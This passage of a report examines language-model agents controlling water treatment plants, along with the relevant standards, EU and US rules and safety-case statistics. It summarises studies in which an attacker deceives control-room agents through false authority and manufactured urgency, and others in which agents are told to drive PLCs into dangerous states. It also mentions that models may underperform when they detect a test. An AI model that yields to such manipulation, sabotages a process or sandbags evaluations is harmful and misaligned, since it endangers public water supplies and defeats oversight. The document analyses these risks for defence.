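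Work with real treatment plants is less advanced. In *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), a language-model agent proposes responses for one tank, and forecasting models predict what each response would do. The data are recordings from the Secure Water Treatment testbed, including an hour of attacks, so the tank can't react to the agent and an error in the forecast would go unnoticed. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests what language models know about wastewater science. That knowledge is useful for an advisor, but the test doesn't show whether a model can run a plant.

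None of these trials measures how many dangerous commands a check stops when a language-model agent runs a treatment plant with failing equipment. The chemical simulations provide the closest evidence.

### When someone lies to the agents

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested in *NRT-Bench* whether an outsider could talk a team of agents into making a plant unsafe. Five agents run a simulated nuclear control room. One is in command, two operate the main parts of the plant, one carries out minor field tasks, and a safety advisor reviews decisions. The same language model plays all five roles in each run. Fixed rules classify every proposed action by its possible impact, and actions with more serious possible effects need approval from a simple program that stands in for a human supervisor.

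The attacker can send up to ten messages in a session and sees a summary of the effect after each one. The attacker poses as an outside body, a member of plant staff, a supplier or another AI system. Tactics include claiming false authority, creating false urgency, building up gradually to a harmful request and trying to extract hidden information. The attacker succeeds if the plant loses any of six critical safety functions. The simulator determines this from the state of the plant, so no AI judge has to decide whether the agents' words were harmful.

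The researchers replayed the same 149 recorded sessions against four models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost a safety function in 8.7 percent of sessions, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-35B in 11.4 percent each, and Gemma-4-26B in 12.1 percent. In 50 sessions, at least one model lost a safety function, but in none did all four.

Lee and colleagues describe these failures as nearly disjoint and suggest that a panel of different models might protect a plant better than any one of them. The results support this less than they seem to, because they are close to what would happen if each model failed independently at its own rate. In that case, at least one model would be expected to fail in about 55 of the 149 sessions, and all four in 0.02. The actual counts were 50 and 0. Some of the failures may also be random, so that a second run of the same model would fail in different sessions. The researchers ran each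 model only once.

A panel of different models may still be useful, because models that fail independently rarely fail at the same time. But a panel that acts only when all four models agree will also block more of the commands the plant needs, and the study did not measure how many. An attacker who knew about the panel could write messages designed to fool all four models.

The replayed sessions probably understate the risk from a determined attacker, because the attacker could not adapt the messages to the model receiving them. In another part of the study, the attacker wrote new messages for each model in response to what happened. GPT-5.4-mini then lost a safety function in 23.7 percent of sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5 percent. The two sets of sessions differ in other ways, so adaptation may not explain the whole increase.

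**Added defenses.** The researchers could switch on ten extra protections, such as a rule that two agents must agree on serious actions and a check on where a message came from, and could separately include a safety advisor. With all ten protections on and the plant starting in normal operation, adding the advisor cut GPT-5.4-mini's losses from 15 to 1 in 72 sessions. For Claude Haiku 4.5, losses rose from 24 to 31. The advisor was the same model as the rest of the team, and in the logs Claude's advisor approved many requests based on false authority that GPT's advisor vetoed, which may explain the difference.

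The fall from 15 to 1 is unlikely to be chance, but the rise from 24 to 31 could easily be. The ten protections show a similar pattern on average. They lowered GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 27.1 to 20.2 percent but barely changed Claude's, which was 36.4 percent without them and 38.5 percent with them. The study therefore gives good evidence that a defense can work for one model and fail to help another, and weaker evidence that it can do harm. A utility that changes its agent's model can't assume that the old test results for its defenses still hold.

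The control room is a simplified text simulation, so these percentages don't apply to real reactors. But a waterworks agent that reads emails, supplier notices or shift notes could face the same kinds of message, and its plant may have far fewer people checking its decisions.

### When the agent is the attacker

*PLCBench* measures whether an AI agent with network access to a PLC and instructions to cause harm can push a physical process into a dangerous state and keep it there. The researchers connected four commercial PLCs to simulated tanks and heaters, then tested five models three times on every combination of PLC and process, for 240 runs in total. An attack counted as successful only if the dangerous state lasted 30 seconds, according to a separate record of the process that the agent could not influence.

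The agents succeeded in 75 runs, or 31.3 percent. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models succeeded in between 5 and 15 each. Results from a weaker model may therefore be a poor guide to what a stronger one can do. GPT 5.5 caused lasting harm at least once on each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process, but in all three attempts on only nine of them.

In 98 runs, the agent never read a valid value from the PLC. A plant's own agent would not face that obstacle, because it has working access from the start. In another 62 runs, the agent changed a value that the process used but did not hold the process at its harmful goal for the full 30 seconds.

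The test used a real PLC, but the tanks and heaters were simulated. No operator was there to respond, and the researchers did not test the defenses they recommend. The 31.3 percent figure therefore measures what agents can do to an exposed, undefended controller. A staffed plant with an independent safety instrumented system could fare much better.

### Mistakes, manipulation and attack

The failures in *OperAItor*, *From Detection to Action* and the sewer, pressure and chlorine trials were mistakes made without anyone trying to mislead the controllers. In *NRT-Bench*, an outsider deceives agents that have legitimate control. *PLCBench* covers deliberate attacks by an AI agent, while *Neuro-Agentic Control* and the KTH study use AI for defence.

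A utility can't rank these dangers by comparing the percentages. Seven stops in 20 is a share of scenarios in which equipment had already failed, and 11.4 percent is a share of sessions in which someone was lying to the agents. To estimate the yearly risk of either, the utility would need to know how often its own equipment fails and how often anyone tries to deceive its agent.

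## What do official guidance, standards and laws require?

Governments have published detailed advice for utilities that want an AI agent to run part of a plant. The relevant safety standards were written mainly for conventional software, and water rules apply whether a person or an AI agent controls the pumps. The European Union's AI law covers some uses in water supply, but its main duties for those uses do not begin until December 2027.

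### The joint guidance of December 2025

Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, co-wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Under its disclaimer, following the guidance is voluntary. Its four principles are that owners should understand the risks of AI and train their staff, consider whether the plant needs AI or an established technology would do, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

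Because AI can fabricate plausible but false information, CISA and ASD's ACSC write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). This could mean only keeping language models out of the safety instrumented system (SIS), or it could also mean not letting them change a chlorine setpoint, because a wrong setpoint can make people ill. The broader reading fits the agencies' definitions better. By "safety" they mean physical safety, and their examples of systems that can harm people include those that deliver chemicals and those that control wastewater treatment.

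The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back into the plant. An advisory agent can work this way because it only needs to read data. An agent that sends commands needs a path in, so the plant loses part of this protection.

The agencies do not rule out active control, but they advise owners to limit it unless a person is involved in the decisions. Where AI updates control logic, they recommend using a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the plant's state to trigger mandatory intervention by a person. For example, an agent might adjust the chlorine dose freely until two analyzers disagreed by 0.3 mg per liter, and an operator would then have to decide what to do.

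Owners should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. The agencies want AI systems to fail without disrupting critical operations, so conventional automation or manual control has to be ready to take over. The agencies give no numbers for these thresholds, so each utility has to work out its own. For example, a waterworks might restore its usual chlorine setpoint and disconnect the agent after three refused commands in an hour. The emergency plan should explain how to run the plant without the agent.

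Another recommendation is to compare an AI system's false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose a detector checks for a chemical overdose once an hour, catches every real one, and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of its other checks. If one real overdose happens each year, the detector also raises about 88 false alarms that year, and a plant that shut down at every alarm would shut down needlessly each of those times.

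Both of the agencies' worked examples are about predictive maintenance, where a wrong answer might lead a utility to replace a generator too early. Neither covers an agent changing a chemical dose, so a utility has to work out much of the detail for that case itself.

### What the safety standards assume

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standards for protective systems. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems in process plants. The IEC's *Functional safety* (2026) collects IEC 61511 in one set.

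Under IEC 61508, engineers identify what could cause harm, estimate the risk, and reduce it until it is tolerable. The preferred method is to design the hazard out, for instance by installing a dosing pump too small to cause a serious overdose. Protective devices such as trips come next, and warnings to users come last. The standard then covers how much engineers can rely on the protective devices.

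Those devices can fail in two ways. A relay wears out at random, and engineers can estimate how often this happens from the records of many similar relays. A design mistake, such as a wrong unit in the code, causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, until someone corrects it. Engineers control design mistakes by writing a specification, tracing each requirement to the code, testing the result and managing every later change. These steps are stricter for devices that the plant depends on more.

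A language model is hard to fit into this scheme for several reasons:

- **Its behavior is not fixed.** The same readings can produce different commands, and a provider may replace the model behind a cloud service. Tests of last month's model may say little about this month's.
- **Nobody can trace its logic.** An engineer can find the line of PLC code that stops a pump when flow stops. No such line exists in a language model, which learned its behavior from data instead of a specification.
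- **It has no stable failure rate.** A model does not wear out like a relay. If it always misjudges the first storm after a drought, its failure rate depends on how often that storm comes, and a test in a wet year would miss the problem.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical adoption of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. It tries to bridge this gap by sorting AI technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough to develop and review class I. Class II also needs other methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough.

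The technical report places deep learning models in class II or III. A large language model probably belongs in class III, because no accepted method exists for verifying everything it might do. Greater capability alone would not change that, since the classes depend on what engineers can demonstrate, not how often a model is right.

The technical report also distinguishes uses by how close the AI is to a safety function. The waterworks examples here are hypothetical.

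| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a waterworks | Are there accepted methods for class III? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety system | A model decides when to trip the dosing pump | No |
| B | Helps engineers develop the safety system | A model writes the trip logic | No |
| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | An agent's dosing commands make trips more frequent | No |
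| D | Has no effect on the safety function, because of separation and limits on its behavior | An agent writes reports from exported data | Yes, existing risk reduction concepts apply |

An agent that controls dosing looks like level C. The technical report's example of that level is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. If an agent doubles the number of times a chlorine trip has to act, it doubles the number of overdoses that get through when the trip fails. An owner could try to move the agent to level D by setting strict limits in the PLC, but would have to show that no permitted sequence of commands could affect the trip.

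### New standards for AI in safety systems

A third edition of IEC 61508 will bring AI into the standard's scope. The draft text published by BSI, the British standards body, applies to class I software, and to class II software if engineers also follow a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope clause does not mention class III. A catalogue entry for the draft of part 1, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), listed a publication date of September 7, 2026, but still marked the document as unpublished.

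Part 1 of ISO/IEC TS 22440 will set requirements for AI inside a safety function, for AI used to design one, and for conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled system, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN. The third category would cover a waterworks that had an agent and an ordinary SIS. Part 3, which will give examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

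Under IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, owners divide a plant into zones, control the connections between them, and choose a level of protection based on how capable an attacker they need to keep out. This would help a utility keep an agent away from the SIS. It would do less to prevent the agent's mistakes, because an authorized agent has already passed the login check when it writes 200 to a register that should hold 20. Giving the agent its own identity would at least help investigators afterward, and CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that logs distinguish the AI from people and ordinary machines.

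### Are the existing standards enough?

The case for relying on existing standards is that they already assume ordinary controls will sometimes fail, since engineers have long had to protect plants from tired operators, stuck valves and faulty controllers. If the safety instrumented system (SIS) is conventional, independent of the agent and able to handle the worst command the agent can send, its designers can treat the language model as one more unreliable part of the plant, without having to prove anything about it.

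This argument is convincing for a single, well-understood hazard such as a chemical overdose, but weaker for a small waterworks with no SIS and for hazards that no trip covers, such as too short a contact time.

IEC 61511 also does little to keep the water supply running. It requires a limit on spurious trips, but a trip is not spurious if an agent has actually overdosed the water. The safety instrumented system would be working correctly each time it tripped, as the safeguards at Pembury did, while the town's stored water drained.

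The existing standards are therefore good enough for designing the protection around an agent, but they do not give an owner an accepted way to approve the agent itself. The draft additions for classes I and II will not change that if language models belong in class III.

### When EU law treats water AI as high-risk

The EU's AI Act sets its most demanding requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, including AI intended as a safety component in running the water supply. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must meet rules on data, documentation, quality management, cybersecurity and human oversight, and must monitor their systems after sale.

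The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 amendment, delayed these duties. For critical infrastructure, the start date moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). The law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), explains that the delay came because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready.

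Systems already in use on the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). However, systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, which could matter to publicly owned waterworks. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside an agent would count as a significant change. If it did not, a utility could install an agent in 2027 and upgrade its model several times without losing the exemption.

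**Is a dosing agent a safety component?** Under the amendment, a system used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimization, efficiency or automation is not a safety component. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is one, even if it is used only for those purposes. A dosing agent sold purely to save chemicals could still leave a town's water without enough chlorine, so the second rule should cover it.

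That conclusion is not certain. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment's official text, emphasizes the provider's intended purpose for the system. It also says the definition was changed to avoid classifying too many systems as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) are narrower, but the Commission wrote them in May, before the amendment. Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the utility must be one that its national government has designated a "critical entity" under a separate law. The draft includes examples of how these limits apply.

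| Example in the draft guidelines | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor for monitoring water pressure | Yes |
| AI that predicts sewer overflows affecting drinking water | Yes |
| AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | Yes |
| AI that predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline with independent safety systems | No |
| AI that warns electricity grid operators of a possible outage | No |

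None of these examples is an agent that changes a chemical dose. The traffic light system is the closest match, because it also acts on what it measures. The gas pipeline example, however, suggests that an agent might not be regulated at a plant with a good SIS, and the Commission says assessors should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. This makes sense for an overdose that the SIS can stop, but it could also leave an agent unregulated when the backup does nothing about the agent's other mistakes.

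The draft gives less weight to loss of service. The Commission excludes one traffic management system partly because it would not directly cause harm, even though it might affect the availability of services. In water supply, loss of service is harder to separate from harm, because an outage can let dirty water into the pipes and leave firefighters without water at the hydrants. The amended law could therefore cover an agent whose worst mistake is to stop the pumps, but no court has settled this.

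The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) would not let a provider avoid the rules by splitting an agent into parts. If one module forecasts demand, another chooses a dose and a third sends the command, the draft treats them as one system. The draft also explains that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) that the final version is expected by the end of 2026.

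Under the AI Act, anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A utility could therefore also become a provider by connecting a general office agent to its dosing pumps. The amendment requires the original provider to share documentation and known weaknesses with the new provider and give it access for testing, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the utility would lack the information it needs to meet its duties.

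### US and UK water rules

The US rules on chemical dosing apply whether a person, a PLC or an agent chooses the dose. They include New Jersey's five percent limit on feed rates, Wisconsin's requirement for a manual override, New Hampshire's requirement for two protections against overfeed, and the federal minimum for chlorine residual. These rules limit the damage an agent can do, but a plant can comply with them for months and still have an agent that handles a storm badly.

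The federal Safe Drinking Water Act also requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their computer and automated systems and to review the assessment every five years. A utility that connects an agent to its plant would have good reason to include the agent in the assessment, though the requirement is to assess risks, not to pass a test.

The UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations, as first made in 2018, required drinking water suppliers serving at least 200,000 people to manage the risks to the computer systems their service depends on. Like IEC 62443, these regulations are mainly about keeping systems secure and running, so they apply more clearly to an intrusion than to a badly chosen setpoint.

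### Who and what the rules miss

Many of these duties do not apply to small utilities. Braham, Minnesota, whose treatment plant stopped after a cyberattack in 2026, has about 1,700 people, roughly half the number at which the federal risk assessment becomes mandatory. A small European waterworks may never be designated a critical entity. Under the Commission's draft, its AI would then not count as high-risk, even if the same product did in a large city.

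Voluntary guidance may not fill the gap. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that senior leaders, plant engineers, AI specialists and a cybersecurity team share responsibility for AI, but a town with two water operators has few of these people. The Commission notes that any buyer may ask for a product that meets the EU's high-risk requirements, so the town can still get some of the protection of the EU rules through its contracts.

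A utility may also acquire AI unintentionally. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that some industrial devices already have AI built in, and they expect more devices that can modify control. A replacement PLC or a software update could introduce such a feature. The agencies advise buyers to use the contract to get details of AI features and the power to switch them off, and to ask whether the vendor can operate without a constant internet connection. A small utility has little bargaining power to insist on any of this.

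Mistakes that do no visible harm can go unreported. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, meaning those that result in death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A two-day loss of a town's water supply might not count as irreversible. The UK regulations, as made in 2018, required reports of incidents with a significant effect on the continuity of supply. If an agent ordered ten times the normal chlorine dose and an interlock blocked it, neither law would clearly require a report.

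These blocked commands would be some of the best evidence of how often agents make dangerous mistakes. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that vendors tell customers when they discover that an AI product can give bad advice or take inappropriate action. But a vendor may never learn of a mistake inside one customer's plant, and the guidance does not require the customer to report it.

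## What evidence would justify letting an agent act on a live plant?

Utilities have no accepted standard for approving language-model agents, so a utility that wants to connect one has to argue in a safety case that the agent is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The setting matters because an agent that is safe at one waterworks may be unsafe at another with a much larger dosing pump.

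### A safety case for a chlorine agent

A safety case has a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom, and reasoning steps between them. Each step holds only if its stated assumptions are true, as Adler and Klaes explain. The top claim needs a number, or nobody can tell when the evidence is sufficient. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example safety case whose top claim is that a coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The example also lists "defeaters", findings that would undo a claim.

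Suppose an agent at the hypothetical waterworks may set the chlorine dose anywhere from 1 to 3 mg per liter. It sends about 27 commands a day, or 10,000 a year. Its safety case needs two top claims:

- **Safety:** the agent's commands cause fewer than one harmful dosing event in 10,000 years.
- **Continued service:** the agent, and the protections that react to it, cut off customers' water less than once in 100 years.

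The numbers are examples, and a real utility would have to agree its own with its regulator. The limit of one harmful event in 10,000 years is strict because, if 10,000 similar plants used the agent, there would still be about one harmful event among them every year. The service claim is needed because a plant could easily meet the safety claim by shutting down whenever there was any doubt.

| What has to be true | Evidence | What would undo it |
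|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one in 1,000 of the agent's commands are unsafe | Trials in conditions like the plant's own | A new version of the model |
| The PLC refuses any dose outside 1 to 3 mg per liter | Engineers send out-of-range values and watch the pump | The agent gets an account that can change the PLC's code |
| Operators restore a safe dose in time | Timed drills without warning | A crew has not run the plant by hand for months |
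| The safety instrumented system (SIS) stops an overdose that gets past the PLC and the operators | Tests of the whole trip, from sample tube to relay | The trip and the agent use the same analyzer |
| Stored water outlasts almost every stop | Records of tank levels and repair times | Trips come too close together for the tanks to refill |

### How much protection does the agent need?

If one command in 1,000 is unsafe, the agent sends 10 unsafe commands a year. With a single layer of protection that fails once in 100 calls, the result is

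10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.1 harmful events a year

or one every ten years. The target is 0.0001 a year. The plant's protections together have to reduce 10 unsafe commands a year by a factor of 100,000.

Engineers limit how much of that reduction they credit to any one layer. According to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, IEC 61511 allows them to credit an ordinary control system with a factor of 10 at most. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails one in 10 times they are needed to act, and one in 100 at best. Engineers can credit an SIS function with more, depending on its safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 2 means between one failure in 100 demands and one in 1,000. Only the most reliable end of SIL 4, the strictest level, reaches one in 100,000, and that is unlikely to be realistic for a town's chlorine pump.

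The utility can get there by combining layers:

| Layer | Assumed failures | Unsafe commands that get past it |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 10 a year |
| PLC limits | 1 in 10 | 1 a year |
| Operator | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 years |
| SIS, at the best end of SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 years |

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) review common mistakes in layer of protection analysis, the standard method for this kind of calculation, which two of them helped create. One of their rules is that a work crew counts as only one layer, even if one operator approves the agent's commands and a colleague on the same shift answers the alarms.

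A protection layer also includes everything that could disable it. Bridges and colleagues report that pressure relief valves at several companies' sites failed in 0.1 to 2 percent of cases, while the shutoff valve next to the relief valve was wrongly closed in about 1 to 4 percent, even with a tag saying it must stay open. Similarly, a chlorine trip with excellent electronics is useless if someone has closed the valve on its sample tube.

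Several layers can miss the same command. Suppose three of the 10 unsafe commands each year set chlorine doses that are within the permitted range but too low for storm water. Neither the PLC limits nor a trip designed for overdoses would stop them, so the utility has to do the calculation separately for overdoses and underdoses. A command check such as the ADMIT gates should get no credit in either calculation until someone has measured how often it fails at that plant.

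The same 10 bad commands a year also affect continued service. If each one caused a trip, and one trip in 100 outlasted the 12 hours of stored water, the town would lose its supply once in ten years, ten times more often than the target. With the PLC limits and the operators acting before the SIS, there would be one trip in ten years and one loss of supply in 1,000 years. Stopping bad commands early therefore helps both the safety claim and the service claim, while a more sensitive SIS helps only the safety claim and makes the service claim harder to meet.

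### Why ten calls a year is too many

Designers usually assume "low demand", meaning that a safety instrumented system (SIS) will have to act no more than once a year. The usual formula for its chance of failure works because a routine test will probably find a broken sensor before the plant needs it. With 10 unsafe commands a year, the next one comes about five weeks after the sensor breaks, on average. If tests are a year apart, the utility will probably discover the broken sensor through an accident.

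Multiplying the calls by the chance of failure also gives the wrong answer for such equipment. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, describes a protective function that breaks once in 25 years and has an annual test. On average it would fail one call in 50. At 100 calls a year, simple multiplication predicts two accidents a year, which is impossible if the function breaks only once in 25 years and staff repair it each time. For a single device that breaks L times a year, with D calls a year and T years between tests, King gives the accident rate as

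H = L × (1 − exp(−DT/2))

A chlorine sensor with the same figures as the earlier turbidity sensor (0.02 failures a year and an annual test) misses one call in 100. At 10 calls a year, multiplying gives 0.1 accidents a year, or one in ten years, while the formula gives 0.02, or one in 50 years. This correction applies only to equipment that stays broken until someone repairs it. An operator who misses one alarm in 100 could miss any of them, so multiplying still gives the right estimate for a human layer, one accident in ten years.

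More frequent testing is a poor solution. In *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) work through the example of a gas system with a mechanical backup. If the safety function is called on 10 times a year, the ordinary calculation requires 18 tests a year to meet a target of one event in 10,000 years. They consider this unrealistic, partly because testing so often wears out the equipment, and suggest counting successful responses to real calls as tests.

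It is better to reduce how often the SIS is called on. In the table of layers, the PLC limits and the operators reduce this to once in ten years, well within the low-demand range. HSE does not let a plant claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The agent in this example sends an unsafe command every five weeks, far more often than the control failures engineers are used to protecting against.

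### What a clean test record proves

If each command has a probability p of being unsafe, the chance of seeing no unsafe commands in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5 percent when p ≈ 3/n, so if all n trials pass without an unsafe command, the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 3/n.

| Trials with no unsafe command | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
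| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Showing that fewer than one in 10,000 of this agent's commands are unsafe would take three years of commands without an unsafe one. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs. With the other layers of protection in place, the agent's rate only has to be below one in 1,000. Showing that takes 3,000 trials without an unsafe command, or less than four months of commands.

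An agent needs to fail considerably less often than the claimed rate to have a good chance of passing the test. If its true failure rate is exactly one in 10,000, it has only a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If its true rate is one in 100,000, the chance rises to 74 percent.

An agent that fails a trial can still meet the target, but it needs more trials to do so. To show a failure rate below 5 percent with 90 percent confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026) requires 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 306 with ten. For the stricter target of one in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, a single failure raises the number of trials from 30,000 to about 47,000. If engineers change the agent to fix the failure, the count starts again because the earlier trials tested a different agent.

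A few months of good results are weak evidence that a system is safe. Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* reports on a Korean trial in which seven AI models chose the coagulant dose every hour and a digital twin checked it before use. During 12 weeks of official verification, the system used 6.88 percent less coagulant and the water stayed clear. Even if all 2,016 hourly decisions in that period were safe and independent of each other, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of unsafe decisions would be about one in 670, or 13 a year.

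### Why 30,000 trials may be worth far fewer

The 3/n rule assumes that each trial is independent and resembles real operation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) warns that existing test cases often don't have the same mix of conditions as real use. Suppose storms account for 1 percent of an agent's commands. A random sample of 30,000 commands then contains about 300 storm commands, so a perfect record shows only that fewer than one storm command in 100 is unsafe. A utility worried about storms has to test many more storm commands and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

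Repeating a scenario adds less evidence than the number of runs suggests. An engineer could run 30 recorded storms 1,000 times each and report 30,000 trials. The repeats would show how much the model's answers vary, but the agent would still have faced only 30 storms. The bound for a new storm is therefore 3/30, or one in 10.

A simulator can also be wrong about which actions are safe. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (2026) describes 187 cases in which a simulation wrongly classed an action as safe with respect to emissions of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. An added check caught 93 of them. If the simulator used for testing makes the same mistake as the digital twin that checks live commands, testing will not reveal it.

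Tests of single commands may reveal little about the risk from a sequence of commands. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that might complete a dangerous task in four steps. Testers try each step ten times, and the agent never succeeds. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the start, these results imply that its chance of completing the task stays below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, that limit holds for only 10 attempts. A waterworks is closer to the second case, because a dose stays where the last command left it. An agent that raises the dose in small steps keeps all its progress, so trials have to include long runs of commands.

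The utility may also not know every kind of failure to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a way to estimate, during testing, an upper bound on the chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind of failure. Testing stops once that bound falls below a chosen threshold. If trials still reveal a new kind of failure every week, the agent isn't ready, even if each kind is rare. But this method also depends on test conditions that resemble real ones.

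Running more trials does not reduce two other problems. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test, so good behavior in a trial may not carry over to the plant. Attackers also choose when to act, and Johnson and colleagues point out that an intelligent adversary can make the true risk much higher than engineers estimated. The 3/n bound covers mistakes in the tested conditions and should not appear in a safety case as evidence about sabotage.

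### From recorded data to live commands

A utility can gather evidence in stages and give the agent more authority only after it passes each one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar order for learned controllers, from tests on stored data to limited live use. It recommends full use only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the procedure for switching back to the old controller. The thresholds below are suggestions for the chlorine agent.

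| Stage | Evidence needed to advance | Trigger to step back |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | No unsafe proposal in any recorded storm, sensor fault or period of manual control | A new model or new instructions, at any later stage, bring the agent back here |
| Simulator | 3,000 varied scenarios with no unsafe command, including long sequences | The simulator's predictions drift away from plant readings |
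| Hardware test bench | With a real PLC, pump and analyzer, the fallback takes over in every staged fault | The fallback fails to start |
| Silent running beside operators | A full year, with no more than four unsafe proposals in 10,000 | A fifth unsafe proposal, or a new kind of dangerous mistake |
| Advice | Operators reject 30 out of 30 deliberately bad suggestions | An operator accepts one |
| Approved commands | Six months in which the plant responds as predicted and every manual drill succeeds | An operator approves an unsafe command, or a drill fails |
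| Bounded action | Wider limits would need a new safety case | The agent causes a trip, or the PLC blocks far more commands than expected |

The silent stage allows four unsafe proposals in 10,000 because the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of unsafe proposals is then still just below one in 1,000. Neither the recorded-data stage nor the silent stage shows how the agent handles the results of its own actions, because recorded data doesn't respond to the agent and operators control the plant during silent running. The test bench and the approved commands help to show this.

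Researchers have tried several of the early stages separately. *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility* evaluates a learned controller partly on recorded data from a working plant that digests sewage sludge. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), GPT-4o read live sensors on a reactor-cooling test bench, advised operators and flagged impossible readings such as negative flows. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (2026) describes an assistant that helps engineers at two gas power plants investigate trips and alarms. It can read plant data but cannot write to the controls. None of these studies shows that a language-model agent can safely send commands to a live plant.

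A two-week trial in which the agent only observes would be too short for a waterworks. *BALLAST* (2026) is a defense that repeatedly changes a control system's configuration to confuse attackers. Its proposed schedule at each new facility is 14 days of observation and 14 days of cautious operation. It must complete 5,000 changes without a violation, and any violation restores the fixed configuration. The clear pass mark and automatic fallback are worth copying. But a utility that tested a chlorine agent for four weeks in a dry summer would not learn how it handles a spring flood or near-freezing water.

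Passing every stage does not authorize the agent to run. Misra and colleagues say that even a good benchmark result does not replace a site engineering review, operator training and approval by an accountable person.

### Keeping the safety case true

**Practised return to manual control.** The operator layer reduces risk by a factor of 10 only if operators can take over. Bridges and colleagues say most companies have no program for testing how people respond to critical alarms. A utility could disconnect the agent without warning and time how long the crew takes to restore a safe dose. In the worked overdose, the tank passed 4 mg per liter after 34 minutes, so a crew that needs 40 minutes fails the drill. By the 3/n rule, 30 successful drills in a row would support a failure rate below one in 10. Four crews each doing one drill a month would need about eight months. Some drills should last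 a whole shift, because running the plant by hand is harder than restoring a setpoint.

A waterworks should review an agent again whenever its model changes, just as it would check a new dosing pump before using it. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, argues that validating an AI system once is not enough, because its model, its data and the plant all change. Vyas and colleagues recommend keeping the model version fixed between updates, logging it with every decision and replaying a set of recorded faults after each update. The new version should pass if its commands pass the plant's checks, even if its wording has changed.

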